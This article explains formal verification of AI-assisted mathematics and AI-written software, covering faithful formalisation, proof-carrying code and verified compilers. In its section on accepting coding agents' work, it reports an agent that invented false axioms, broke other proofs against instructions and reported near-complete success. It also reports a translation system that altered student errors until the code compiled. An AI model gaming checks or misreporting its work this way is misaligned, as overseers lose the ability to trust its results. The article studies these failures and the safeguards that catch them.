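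Rewriting a proof can also help, as Sernau's version shows, but a proof's line count doesn't reliably predict how much computation it takes to check. A single line can call a tactic that produces an enormous proof term or start a long computation in the kernel. The compact proof still took five hours to pass all six kernels.

### Proved but not yet explained

None of the checks shows why the hypothesis is true. Terence Tao ranked three AI-assisted results announced on 20 November by how "digested" they were. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that this proof came last because it existed only in Lean.

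On the same day, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of the generalized hypothesis by Alessandro Masullo, written without AI. The mathematician Brian Conrad had already spent months on the draft, but within hours of its release several readers told Vakil they had found problems using AI models. The draft had no formal version for a kernel to check, so readers had to look for mistakes in the argument itself.

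Rubinstein has begun to turn Alpöge's proof into ordinary mathematics in a guide written with Claude and two other AI systems. The second draft, dated 22 November, has 265 pages and covers only the zeta function. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality and reduces that inequality to thirteen further hypotheses in classical language. The guide doesn't fully prove any of the thirteen, and it refers readers back to the Lean code for some of what it needs.

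## Does the checked statement say what people think it says?

When a tactic translates a goal into data for a reflective checker, the kernel checks the translation. It does not check the translation when someone turns an informal claim, such as a theorem in a journal article, into a formal statement. In the terms Nagashima (2026) uses in *ProofStudio*, the kernel does verification but not validation. Verification shows that a statement follows from its assumptions, while validation checks whether it is the statement people intended.

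On the Xena blog, Kevin Buzzard gives a two-line example of how validation can fail. Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Buzzard's Lean version is

`∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n`

This statement is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Yet it looks right, and Lean compiles it without errors.

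Nobody could prove this version, so anyone who tried would discover the mistake. A mistake that makes the statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. Suppose the author tries to exclude zero but types `a < 0` instead of `0 < a`. No natural number is below zero, so the condition never holds and the statement is true whatever comes after it. Lean would accept a very short proof of this "Fermat's Last Theorem", with no kernel bug and no extra axiom. Comparator would accept it too if the challenge file contained the same mistake.

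### Statements that take thousands of lines

Anyone who knows Lean can find either slip by reading one line. Checking a statement takes much more work when it uses notions that Mathlib doesn't yet define. The Hodge conjecture, a Millennium Prize problem in geometry, uses several. According to Xena, a proposed formal statement of the conjecture relies on over 10,000 lines of code on top of Mathlib, all of which are needed just to state the conjecture, not to prove it.

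The classification of finite simple groups lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups, which are several infinite families and 26 exceptions called sporadic groups. The company Axiom Math announced a Lean proof of the classification in the autumn of 2026. The file containing the statement imports more than 250,000 lines from Tau Ceti, an AI-written library. Buzzard estimates that about 5,600 of those lines affect the statement's meaning because they contain the definitions, including those of the sporadic groups. He had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the sporadic groups carefully.

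Johan Commelin had already raised this concern in a November 2024 discussion among Lean users on Zulip. He argued that people should write the statement of the classification themselves, even if AI came to supply the proofs.

A hard theorem can have a short statement. In October, an OpenAI model proved that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8, a result that mathematicians had not expected anyone to reach without proving the full Riemann hypothesis. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) notes that the formal statement takes nine lines and uses Mathlib's own definition of the zeta function, which leaves little room for error or cheating. How much a reader has to check depends mostly on how much of the subject a trusted library already covers.

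### OpenAI's October release

That result was among those in the 722 papers on 372 open problems that OpenAI released on 6 October. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI promised Lean versions of "many of the proofs", with more to follow. The release notes, as quoted in the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), warned that some of the results without Lean code "could have issues". OpenAI soon withdrew three papers, none of them formalised, because one argument contained a sign error that also undermined two proofs that depended on it.

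About 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. Xena reports that for around 38 of these, roughly one in eight, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. Paper 194, for example, claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean file is the paper's Corollary 5.4, an impressive result that falls short of the conjecture. OpenAI never claimed otherwise. Buzzard has the impression that the company published whatever formalisations it had finished by then.

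These 38 cases are gaps in coverage, which a reader can find by comparing the Lean statement with the paper's abstract. They don't show that any of the other 250 or so statements are wrong. But four days after the release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed the formal statements matched the original problems, and in mid-November Buzzard still described the checking as unsystematic.

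The mathematician Benjamin Friedman objects to calling such problems solved on the day of release. In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Friedman calls belief in a Lean-verified claim "basically an appeal to authority". That seems too strong for a nine-line statement, which readers can inspect themselves, but it is fair for a statement with 5,600 lines of definitions, because nearly everyone has to rely on someone else having read them.

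### How often do translations go wrong?

Autoformalisation is the translation of informal mathematics into a formal language by machine. A translation is faithful if it keeps the meaning of the original. Developers used to judge their systems mainly by how much of the output compiled. *MathAtlas* (2026), a benchmark drawn from more advanced mathematics, counts a translation as correct only if it compiles and is faithful. It notes that earlier tests of faithfulness used olympiad or undergraduate problems and ignored definitions, which account for most of the reading burden in the classification.

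Meta's attempt to formalise 26 textbooks, announced in spring 2026, shows how much the two measures can differ. It produced about 500,000 lines of Lean with 45,000 declarations, all of which compiled. Meta also checked for faithfulness, but mostly with other AI models. For one book, Meta reported success on 56% of the target statements. Jack McCarthy, a member of the Lean community, looked through them and could not find one without a fatal error.

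Later projects have done much better. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that experts were satisfied with Anthropic's formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem in September and with Axiom's projects that autumn. General satisfaction is weaker evidence than a line-by-line reading, and Buzzard had not heard of anyone completing such a reading for the sporadic groups.

One way to measure unfaithfulness without relying on anyone's reading is to check whether Lean accepts proofs of two different answers to the same question. Suppose a problem asks for the positive number whose square is 9, and the translation leaves out "positive". Lean can then confirm both 3 and −3, so the formal problem differs from the original. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) applied this test to 626 competition problems, each with a single correct answer. The test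 flagged 1.8% of GPT-5.6 Sol's translations, or about 11. The true rate of unfaithful translations could be higher, because the test misses those that still allow only one answer.

The same test flagged many more statements from three smaller open-weight models. Two judges read the flagged statements and agreed that 187 (83.1%) were unfaithful and 17 were faithful, but disagreed about the rest. When the judges learned that two answers had passed and had to explain why, both changed their verdict on all 17. They had missed the errors in those statements on a careful reading and found them only with the help of a proof.

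Lean can also test translations of claims known to be false. *FaithformBench* (2026) uses Lean's kernel to settle whether a translated reasoning step is true. If the original step is false and Lean proves the translation, the translation has changed the step's meaning.

Such changes are common. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' written proofs into Lean one step at a time. Experts judged the translation unfaithful for 18 of 1,038 correct steps (under 2%) and 22 of 117 incorrect steps (almost 19%). In many of the unfaithful translations, the student's mistake stopped the Lean code from compiling, and the system kept revising the code until the mistake was gone, despite instructions to preserve the student's meaning. In others, the system turned a student's vague statement into a stronger claim.

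Autoformalisation was about ten times less reliable on steps that contained errors, which is a serious problem for anyone using it to find them. Repairing a faulty step does less harm when the goal is only to find out whether the theorem is true, because the repaired proof still proves it.

Most of these studies give one verdict for a whole statement, which doesn't show where a problem lies. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (Feng, Mao and colleagues, 2026) instead matches individual phrases of the informal text with parts of the formal one and labels each match. Its benchmark has 460 items and 4,982 matches. It also records the assumptions behind each judgement, because a phrase can be faithful under one reading but not another.

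### A proved theorem and an unchecked argument

Mathematicians usually want more from a proof than the truth of the theorem. They also learn methods from it and reuse its lemmas. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) argues that a Lean proof may give no support to the written proof published beside it.

They distinguish two tasks. In the easier one, the theorem already has a faithful formal statement, and an AI uses a written proof as a guide to produce any Lean proof of that statement. The harder task is to translate an entire text, including every definition, lemma and argument, without changing its meaning. People often speak as though they had done the harder task when they have done only the easier one.

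In one small example, Bastounis and colleagues gave ChatGPT a faulty proof that the polynomial p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)², but at x = 0 that product is −1, while p(0) is 1. They asked ChatGPT to write that argument in Lean, and it returned a valid proof based on the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1). The theorem is true and Lean has checked it, but the original argument is still wrong.

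Their main example is OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time. Lemma 8.6 of the paper is about an equation Nφ = F, where F is a known periodic function of two variables, φ is the unknown, and N takes a derivative in one fixed direction. The lemma limits the size of φ and its first m derivatives in terms of F:

- In the paper, the limit depends on F and its first m + 4 derivatives.
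- In the closest Lean theorem, it depends on derivatives of F up to order m + 5.

The difference comes from how the two proofs add up a series. Both break F into waves, each with a frequency k. Solving the equation can multiply the size of a wave by about |k|, and taking m derivatives multiplies it by |k|ᵐ. If F has m + 4 bounded derivatives, the wave at frequency k starts with a size of at most about 1/|k|ᵐ⁺⁴, so it ends up with a size of at most about 1/|k|³. In two dimensions, the sum of 1/|k|³ over all nonzero frequencies is finite. The Lean proof uses a series with 1/|k|⁴ instead, so it needs F to have one more bounded derivative.

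The Lean version is therefore weaker, and Bastounis and colleagues found the same extra derivative in several related theorems. Their second example is a bound on the effect of a pressure term. The Lean bound contains a quantity that the paper's bound does not, and comes from a different argument.

This does not cast doubt on the final theorem. Lean accepted it without the stronger version of Lemma 8.6, and Bastounis and colleagues agree that it is correct. They also do not claim that the written proof contains a mistake. But Lean has checked only the weaker version of the lemma, so anyone who wants to use Lemma 8.6 as printed has to check the printed argument.

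AI can help find such mismatches. When Bastounis and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra about each of the two passages, it described the discrepancy in a little over three minutes. But they had told it where to look, and they say checking the details by hand is delicate and very time-consuming.

People can disagree about the original statement even when its translation is perfect. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*, OpenAI says it proved statements C and D in the official wording of the Millennium Prize problem. Those statements allow an outside force, which the proof needs because its fluid starts at rest. Howlett, in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, reports that the proof seems to qualify for the prize only through "a controversial loophole". Lean cannot settle this because the dispute is about which problem the official wording was meant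 to pose.

### Is faithful translation impossible in principle?

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no AI can translate every mathematical text faithfully. Their argument starts with an imaginary textbook that lists all polynomials with integer coefficients in a certain number of variables. The textbook picks one of them, p(n, x₁, …, xₖ), and continues as follows:

1. Let N be the least natural number n for which p(n, x₁, …, xₖ) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers.
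2. Let r = 1/(N + 1).
3. Then clearly (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

The last line is school algebra, but it has a meaning only if N exists. If the equation has a solution for every n, there is no N and no r. A faithful translator therefore has to find out whether N exists, and should refuse to translate the passage if it doesn't.

No algorithm can do this for every polynomial. For any computer program, one can construct a polynomial of this kind, with at most nine unknowns, whose equation has a solution for a given n exactly when the program halts on input n. For that polynomial, N exists exactly when the program runs forever on some input.

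This question is harder than the halting problem, which asks about a single input. A machine that could answer any halting question could test inputs 0, 1, 2 and so on until it found one on which the program runs forever, if there is one. But if the program halts on every input, this search never ends, and Bastounis and colleagues prove that no other way of using the machine avoids the problem.

The arithmetical hierarchy ranks questions about numbers by how often they alternate between "there is" and "for every". The halting problem is on the first level and the question about N is on the second. With more elaborate definitions of N, the question can be on any higher level. When Bastounis and colleagues call faithful autoformalisation "harder than any computational problem", they mean that no finite level contains all the cases.

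They also show what happens if an AI keeps guessing translations until Lean accepts one. Take p = x₁ + x₂ − n. For every n, the equation p = 0 has the solution x₁ = n, x₂ = 0, so N doesn't exist. But Mathlib's function `sInf` returns the least element of a set of natural numbers, or 0 if the set is empty. With that function, N becomes 0, r becomes 1, and Lean accepts the algebra, even though the original passage has no meaning when N doesn't exist.

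This argument is mathematically correct, but it has little bearing on ordinary work. It applies to a translator that must always produce either a faithful translation or a correct refusal, but not to one that may also answer "I can't tell" or ask the author. Human translators face the same limit, since nobody has a general method for deciding whether N exists. Similarly, people prove theorems even though no algorithm can decide which statements have proofs.

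Authors who write "the least n such that" normally have a reason to believe that such an n exists. A translator can include that reason in the formal text. Lean's `Nat.find` function returns the least number with a given property, but requires a proof that there is one. With `Nat.find` in place of `sInf`, the bad translation above would not have compiled. The errors found in Meta's textbooks and in the students' proofs did not involve undecidable questions, and better systems can make fewer of them.

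### Testing a formal statement

The most effective remedy is to keep the statement short and build it from definitions that many people already use. Experts have reviewed Mathlib's definitions, and thousands of later theorems depend on them, so a serious mistake would probably have caused problems in some of those theorems. But Bastounis and colleagues point out that one wrong definition in Mathlib could undermine every result built on it. Reusing definitions also doesn't help with concepts that Mathlib lacks.

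For a new definition, people can prove test lemmas, which are simple facts that should hold if the definition is right. A test lemma for Fermat's Last Theorem might be that the conditions allow a = 1 and exclude a = 0. This catches both of the slips described earlier. For a sporadic group, one can prove that the group is simple and has the right number of elements. Carneiro recalled in the Zulip Chat Archive that some mathematicians had proposed using these properties as the definition, "the group which is simple and has order <big number>". He called such definitions technically true but not helpful. The properties would make good tests, though, because they share almost nothing with the usual constructions.

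Another approach is to compare two formalisations by different people. *Formal Abstract of the CFSG* (van Doorn, 2019) presents a statement of the classification that people wrote in an earlier version of Lean, with most of the sporadic groups given explicitly by generators and relations. Someone could translate it into current Lean and compare it with Axiom's statement.

It is more useful to compare the two versions' definitions than only their final theorems. Any two proved statements imply each other, so proving the final theorems equivalent would show nothing about their meaning. For each sporadic group, one would instead prove that the two constructions give the same group up to renaming its elements. A mistake could then remain only if both teams had made it, perhaps by copying it from the same book.

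People can also have an AI translate the Lean text back into English and compare the result with the original. Bastounis and colleagues object that the back-translation may be unfaithful too. The comparison therefore can't guarantee that the Lean text is faithful, but it can still catch many errors. Of the 40 unfaithful steps in *LeanSide*, only four involved a mistake in translating from Lean into English, and in three of those the translation into Lean was also wrong. The model that translates back should not see the original text, or it may repeat what the author meant instead of what the code means.

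### Evidence from the proof itself

In the Xena post, Buzzard writes that "by far the strongest evidence" for the correctness of the classification's formal statement is that Axiom's code proves it.

This is because most mistakes would have made the theorem false. Suppose an error in the definition of the Monster, the largest sporadic group, had produced some other group. The list would then omit the real Monster, which is a finite simple group, so the statement that the list is complete would be false and could not be proved.

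However, this protects only against mistakes that make a statement too strong. If someone had accidentally added an extra group to the list, every finite simple group would still be on it, and the proof would still work. The slip with `a < 0` also weakens the statement, leaving nothing to prove in Fermat's Last Theorem.

A misstated theorem is also harder to notice when there is no known proof to compare against. Axiom's agents were following a published proof of a known theorem, so a statement that had become too weak might have stood out as suspiciously easy to prove. If an AI tries many open problems and some of the formal statements are accidentally too weak, those will be among the first it solves, so misstated problems will be overrepresented among its successes.

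Counterexamples are different, because a conjecture that someone has accidentally stated too strongly is easy to refute. For example, setting all three variables to zero refutes Buzzard's version of Fermat's Last Theorem. According to Leech and colleagues, 78 of the 372 results in OpenAI's release are counterexamples. A reader checking one should first look at the case it uses and ask whether the person who made the conjecture meant to include it.

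## Can the same design certify AI-written code?

A program, like a formula, is data, so people can state and prove theorems about it in a proof assistant. The proof can then accompany the program, as a certificate accompanies a solver's answer. Computer scientists developed this arrangement in the 1990s so that computers could safely run code from strangers.

### Code that arrives with a proof

George Necula introduced proof-carrying code in a 1997 paper. The receiver of a program publishes a policy, such as "never read memory outside the packet". The sender does the hard work of proving that the program obeys the policy, and supplies the proof with the program. The receiver checks the proof before running the program, so it doesn't have to trust the sender.

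An early application was packet filters, small programs that an operating system runs on each incoming network packet. Suppose a filter contains the instruction "if the packet is longer than 20 bytes, read byte 20", with bytes numbered from 0. The receiver runs a verification-condition generator, a program that goes through the code and writes down what must be true for each step to obey the policy. For this instruction it produces "for every length n, if n > 20, then 20 < n", which the sender can easily prove. If someone deletes the length test on the way, the generator instead produces "for every length n, 20 < n", which is false, so no proof of it will pass.

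The receiver still has to trust the generator, a large program with the instruction set and the policy built in. Foundational proof-carrying code, which Andrew Appel and colleagues developed from about 2000, removes the generator from the trusted base. The receiver defines in the logic what each machine instruction does and what "safe" means, and the sender proves from those definitions that the program is safe. The instruction definitions give meaning to the program's bytes, as the denotation gives meaning to the data in a reflective checker.

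A language model can take the sender's place. *May June 2025 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) describes a prototype that generates a precondition for every dangerous function call and requires the model to prove it. Users don't have to write any formal logic. In the case study, the model wrote file-handling code in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, and the proof ruled out one kind of path traversal, in which a crafted file name reaches outside the permitted folder. The model succeeded on its first attempt, using 3,350 tokens.

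### From a theorem to a running program

A theorem about code describes a mathematical object, but people run programs on physical machines. Several links connect the two:

- **Specification.** It must demand what users need.
- **Model of the language.** It must match the language's real behaviour. A model in which whole numbers have no maximum size would miss every overflow.
- **Compiler.** It must preserve the program's meaning.
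- **Runtime.** It must manage memory correctly.
- **Environment.** The operating system, the hardware and the callers must behave as the proof assumes.

If any link fails, the program can misbehave even though the theorem is true. Some projects also depend on a translation step, because they prove theorems about a translated copy of the code. The Ethereum Foundation lists what users must trust in a Lean proof about SP1, a system that runs programs for the RISC-V processor design. The list includes the tool that translates SP1's constraints from Rust into Lean and the tool that translates the official description of RISC-V.

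How many links need trust depends on where the proof stops.

| Link | Proof about source code | The same, with a verified compiler | Proof about machine code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | trusted | trusted | trusted |
| Model of the source language | trusted | drops out | not needed |
| Compiler | trusted | proved | not needed |
| Model of the processor | not used | trusted | trusted |
| Operating system and hardware | trusted | trusted | trusted |

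The middle column omits the model of the source language because both proofs use it. CompCert, a C compiler verified in Rocq, has a formal definition of C. One proof shows that the program meets its specification under that definition, and another shows that the compiled code behaves as the definition says. Even if the definition misdescribed C, the two proofs together would still show that the compiled code meets the specification.

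A proof about machine code doesn't rely on the compiler. In *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, Leip (2026) presents one that covers a whole Linux process running a 64-bit x86 program, including the standard C library. The method works for any source language and for hand-written machine code. But in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) calls the trusted part "still huge", because it includes formal models of both the processor and Linux.

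### A sorting function that returns nothing

None of these methods removes the specification from the trusted base. Suppose someone asks an AI for a function that sorts a list of numbers, and specifies only that the output must be in ascending order. This Lean function qualifies:

`def sort (xs : List Nat) : List Nat := []`

The function ignores its input and returns the empty list. An empty list counts as sorted because it has no two elements in the wrong order, so Lean accepts a one-line proof that the function's output is always sorted.

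Obvious repairs to the specification still allow wrong outputs. For the input [3, 1, 3], the correct output is [1, 3, 3], but each of the weaker specifications below also allows an incorrect one.

| Requirements, added one at a time | A wrong output that still passes |
|---|---|
| ascending order | [ ] |
| same length as the input | [0, 0, 0] |
| every output number occurs in the input | [1, 1, 1] |
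| every input number occurs in the output | [1, 1, 3] |
| every number occurs equally often in both | none |

The last requirement is that the output is a permutation of the input. The specification needs only this and ascending order. Nagashima uses the same two requirements for an insertion-sort example in five proof assistants.

People can test such a specification before anyone writes the function by trying to prove that it allows only one output for each input. If it requires only ascending order, the proof fails because both [ ] and [1, 3, 3] are allowed for the same input. Adding the permutation requirement makes the proof succeed. The specification still doesn't cover speed. A function that tries every arrangement until it finds an ascending one also meets it, but a list of 20 different numbers has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ arrangements.

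### What AI has proved about software

The largest project so far took its specifications from the tests in Google's OSS-Fuzz service, which looks for bugs in open-source libraries by feeding them huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes. Each test has an entry point, a short program that passes the input to the library. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes the project, a collaboration with the company Theorem to turn these tests into proofs. The proofs cover every input under 64 MB, rather than only those someone has time to run.

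*Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that, for 239 entry points in 123 libraries, Claude proved that the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion. Rocq's kernel checked the proofs, and the work took a few weeks. The proofs assume a single-threaded program with all its libraries built in, a fixed memory budget, a RISC-V processor and a particular model of Linux.

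Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) reports that the proofs run to about 180 million lines. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) gives a figure of about 600,000 lines of proof for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, or 33 per instruction. It also reports that Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the tests had missed, including a buffer overflow in the XML library libexpat.

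These results are weaker than "123 verified libraries" suggests. A sorting function that always returns the empty list never crashes, so it would pass. The theorems also don't cover the different machine code that most people run on x86 or Arm processors. Those users benefit from the bug fixes, but they can extend the guarantee to their own copies only by trusting a compiler.

Google DeepMind's project on the messaging app Signal proves much stronger properties. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes AI agents that wrote roughly 6.5 million lines of Lean proof about Signal's unmodified reference code, compiled for Arm processors. One of the properties is forward secrecy, which keeps old messages secret if an attacker later steals a key. The proofs depend on about 26,000 trusted lines, which contain the specifications and the model of the processor.

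AI has also extended systems that people had verified by hand. CertiCoq is a compiler for Rocq's own programming language, and one of its stages gives every intermediate result a name, so that f(g(x) + 1) becomes a = g(x), b = a + 1, f(b). Zoe Paraskevopoulou had earlier tried to prove this stage correct but set the work aside because it was complex and time was short. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (Paraskevopoulou, 2026) describes how Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proof, about 7,800 lines in 96 hours. Claude used a human proof for a similar stage as a template, and that proof had taken experts several months. The new theorem covers only programs that finish. For programs that run forever, Claude proved by counterexample that the template's method does not carry over. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) reports that parallel coding agents ported CompCert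 from Rocq to Lean in six weeks.

*AI-Assisted Completion of CertiGC Proofs* (Wang, 2026) reports on a harder kind of change, one that made an assumption behind the old proof false. CertiGC is a verified garbage collector, a program that frees memory another program no longer needs. It copies the young objects still in use to an older region and discards the rest. Its search for objects in use relied on no old object pointing to a young one, which was true as long as objects never changed. Once programs could update old objects, the collector could miss a young object that only an old one pointed to, and discard it too early.

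The new version keeps a list of old-to-young pointers. OpenAI's coding agent Codex proposed the matching condition for the proof, that every such pointer is on the list, and Wang accepted it after review. Rocq then accepted the main theorem. A later audit found that the assumptions linking the C program to the theorem still included the old condition, "no old-to-young pointers". Rocq reported no error because the proof was valid, but with that assumption it would have covered only programs that never use the new feature.

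### How quickly the models improved

Models got good at this quickly. GPT-3.5 produced errors on 520 of 579 theorems from Verdi, a framework for verified distributed systems, according to an earlier study cited in *A Case Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs in Verification* (Bayazıt, Li and Si, 2025). *RAIN* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent on 100 theorems drawn at random from real Rocq projects, and the agent proved 91 in one run each. Most of these were fairly easy, since 89 had human proofs of at most 30 steps.

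Those tests supply the theorem, whereas VeriBench gives a model a short Python program or its description and asks for Lean code, unit tests, theorems and proofs. *Can We Secure AI With Formal Methods* (2025) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet got only 12.5% of VeriBench's 113 tasks to compile. Such figures are now mostly outdated, because in 2026 ten agents wrote and proved a complete compression library in Lean. Benchmarks that have the model write the theorem are also hard to score, because checking the proof alone would give full marks to the sorting function that returns an empty list.

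### When to accept a coding agent's work

A coding agent edits files, so it can change the question as well as the answer. Zhou and colleagues therefore ignore the agent's own report of success and apply four tests:

- Rocq accepts the whole project.
- The theorem's statement is the same as before the agent started.
- The file contains no command that skips a proof, such as `Admitted`.
- The project contains no new axioms.

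These tests catch common shortcuts, but they would miss an agent that redefined "sorted" to be true of every list. A check for coding agents should therefore compare definitions too, as comparator does, or prevent the agent from editing them.

In *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries*, Sun, Fong and colleagues (2026) gave an agent such rules only in its instructions. They removed the proofs from a verified copy of curve25519-dalek, a cryptographic library that Signal uses, leaving 1,178 gaps for the agent to fill. After 451 rounds of work, the agent reported that 97.1% of the library's proof conditions were done.

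An audit found that 11 of the proofs relied on axioms the agent had invented, and all but one of those axioms were false. The false axioms typically stated something about a function's output without requiring that the value came from that function, which is like assuming that r = a + b for every number r. Another five proofs worked on their own but broke proofs in other modules. The instructions had forbidden both inventing axioms and breaking other proofs. The only rule that held throughout was also the only one enforced by a program, which was that the specification under proof must not change.

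The agent was capable of doing the work honestly. In fresh sessions, the same model proved corrected versions of all 11 properties for $45. Sun and colleagues traced the inventions to long sessions in which the agent kept rereading its growing record.

The final system, CryptoProver, has eight automatic checks. One rejects new axioms, another rechecks every file the agent has edited, and a third protects the definitions used in the specifications. A fourth stops the agent from copying the original proof out of the project's history. A copied proof would still be valid, but it would not test whether the agent can write one itself.

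With these checks in place, CryptoProver wrote the library's proofs and internal specifications in 11.4 hours for $467, while the original human effort took three people five months. But the verifier it used, Verus, passes its verification conditions to the SMT solver z3 and accepts the answers. Readers therefore have to trust z3, which they don't have to do for Claude's Rocq proofs.

### Bugs in and around proved code

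The compression library, lean-zip, comes with a theorem that compressing and then decompressing any data under one gigabyte gives back the original. Two functions that left the data unchanged would also satisfy this theorem, but other proofs in lean-zip cover the compression format. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break the library. The author removed the theorems so that Claude wouldn't know the code was verified, then had Claude test the program. Claude ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours and more than 105 million executions.

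It found no memory faults in the verified code. The overflow it found was in Lean's runtime, which adds 24 bytes for bookkeeping to the size of any byte array it creates. If a program asks for 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes, the sum is too large for a 64-bit number and wraps round to 23. The runtime then reserves 23 bytes but lets the program write far more. A 156-byte ZIP file was enough to trigger this. Because the fault was in the runtime, it affected every Lean program that handled byte arrays.

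Claude also found that lean-zip would crash on a small file whose header listed its contents as several exabytes. The fault was in the code that reads ZIP headers, and nobody had stated any theorem about that code. Here the failure was in the specification, which left out a part of the program that outsiders could reach.

Specifications can also be wrong about the parts they cover. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes security software that AI agents wrote and verified in SPARK, a version of the programming language Ada designed for verification. An agent swapped two fields in the step that derives encryption keys for SSH, the standard protocol for logging in to remote machines. Every proof obligation still passed, so the specification must not have constrained their order. The program completed the opening exchange with OpenSSH, the usual SSH implementation, but the first encrypted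 packet failed.

Earlier studies of software verified by people found faults in similar places. In 2011, Xuejun Yang and colleagues tested C compilers on randomly generated programs. According to kirancodes.me, they found no bugs in CompCert's verified optimisation stages but found some in its unverified front end. In 2017, Pedro Fonseca and colleagues found sixteen bugs in three verified distributed systems, one of them built with Verdi. Most were in the unverified code that connects such a system to the network and the disk, which is part of the environment assumed in the proofs. The others were in specifications and verification tools, and none was in the protocols.

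This is good evidence that proofs work for the code they cover. It also gives testers a reason to focus on the code without proofs, because an attacker who knows which parts have proofs will try the others.

### Who writes the specification?

When AI writes both the code and the proof, people can still control the specification by taking it from something that already exists. Anthropic and Theorem used the libraries' existing tests. For a second library, an implementation of the ChaCha20 cipher, Sun and colleagues used human-written specifications based on the published standard.

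The AI can safely write the specifications for a program's internal functions. Suppose `sort` calls a helper function that merges two lists, and the AI specifies only that the merged list is ascending. The proof that `sort` returns a permutation will fail, because the helper's specification doesn't guarantee that it keeps every number. If the specification claims more than the helper does, the helper's own proof will fail. As Sun and colleagues point out, people therefore only have to fix and review the outermost specifications, along with anything unproved that the proof relies on.

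For Signal, a human-guided agent wrote the specifications. The trusted part is 26,000 lines, about 0.4% of the length of the proofs, but that is still as long as several books, and a mistake in a model of the processor is easy to miss. People can test a processor model by running the same instructions on it and on a real chip. They can test a specification by checking that it rejects programs with deliberate errors, such as a `sort` that drops duplicates. They can also test the finished program against one written independently, as happened with OpenSSH.

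Sometimes the AI writes everything, including the specification. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, discuss a report by Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic. He had Claude Opus 5.5 describe part of the company's software in Lean, and got 16 sets of bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. Tolmach and Klaus consider this an excellent way to find bugs, but say it does not yet show whether the code is correct. Anyone can confirm a bug by running the program, so it matters little who wrote the specification that led to it, but a proof that there are no bugs can be trusted only if the specification is right.

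Keles would stop using the phrase "formally verified software" and always name the proved properties instead. When verification took experts years, people could assume the experts had chosen properties worth proving, and other researchers reviewed and built on the result. AI now produces far more proofs than those researchers can review. Keles also thinks some software, such as user interfaces, has no single definition of correctness. An AI could prove that a booking form never crashes and never charges a customer twice, but the designers would still have to watch people use the form to see whether they can make a booking.

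## Can it certify a safety argument about an AI system?

Before people put an AI system to use, they may have to make a safety case, which is an argument, supported by evidence, that the system is safe enough for that use. How much of a safety case a proof assistant can certify depends on the claims in it. These can be about the function a neural network computes, a system's effects in the world, or how a system will behave after it changes itself.

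### Claims about what a network computes

A neural network turns one list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, into another, such as a score for each possible label. Once training has fixed its weights, the network is a very large arithmetic formula, so people can prove theorems about it. The property they have studied most is robustness, which means that changing a given input by up to a set amount never changes which label scores highest.

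Programs called neural-network verifiers search for an input that breaks such a property. Anyone can confirm a counterexample by running the network on it, but checking a report that none exists requires a certificate, as it does when a SAT solver reports that a formula has no solution.

Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, present a checker for certificates from the verifier Marabou. They proved it sound in Imandra, a theorem prover whose programs also run as ordinary code. Their worked example is a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1:

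- f₁ = ReLU(2x₁ + x₂)
- f₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)
- y = 2f₂ − f₁

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. Suppose an output y between 4 and 5 would be unsafe. The certificate splits the problem into two cases, depending on whether the neuron f₂ is off (its input is negative or zero) or on.

If f₂ is off, then f₂ = 0. An unsafe output would have to satisfy the equation 2f₂ − f₁ − y = 0 and the bounds 0 − f₂ ≥ 0, f₁ ≥ 0 and y − 4 ≥ 0. The certificate lists how many times to take each of these. Here it takes the first bound twice and everything else once:

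(2f₂ − f₁ − y) + 2(0 − f₂) + f₁ + (y − 4) = −4

The first bracket is zero and the other terms cannot be negative, so they cannot add up to −4. Therefore, no unsafe output exists in this case. If f₂ is on, it is at most 1, because x₂ − x₁ is at most 1. Replacing 0 − f₂ with 1 − f₂ gives a total of −2, which is also impossible.

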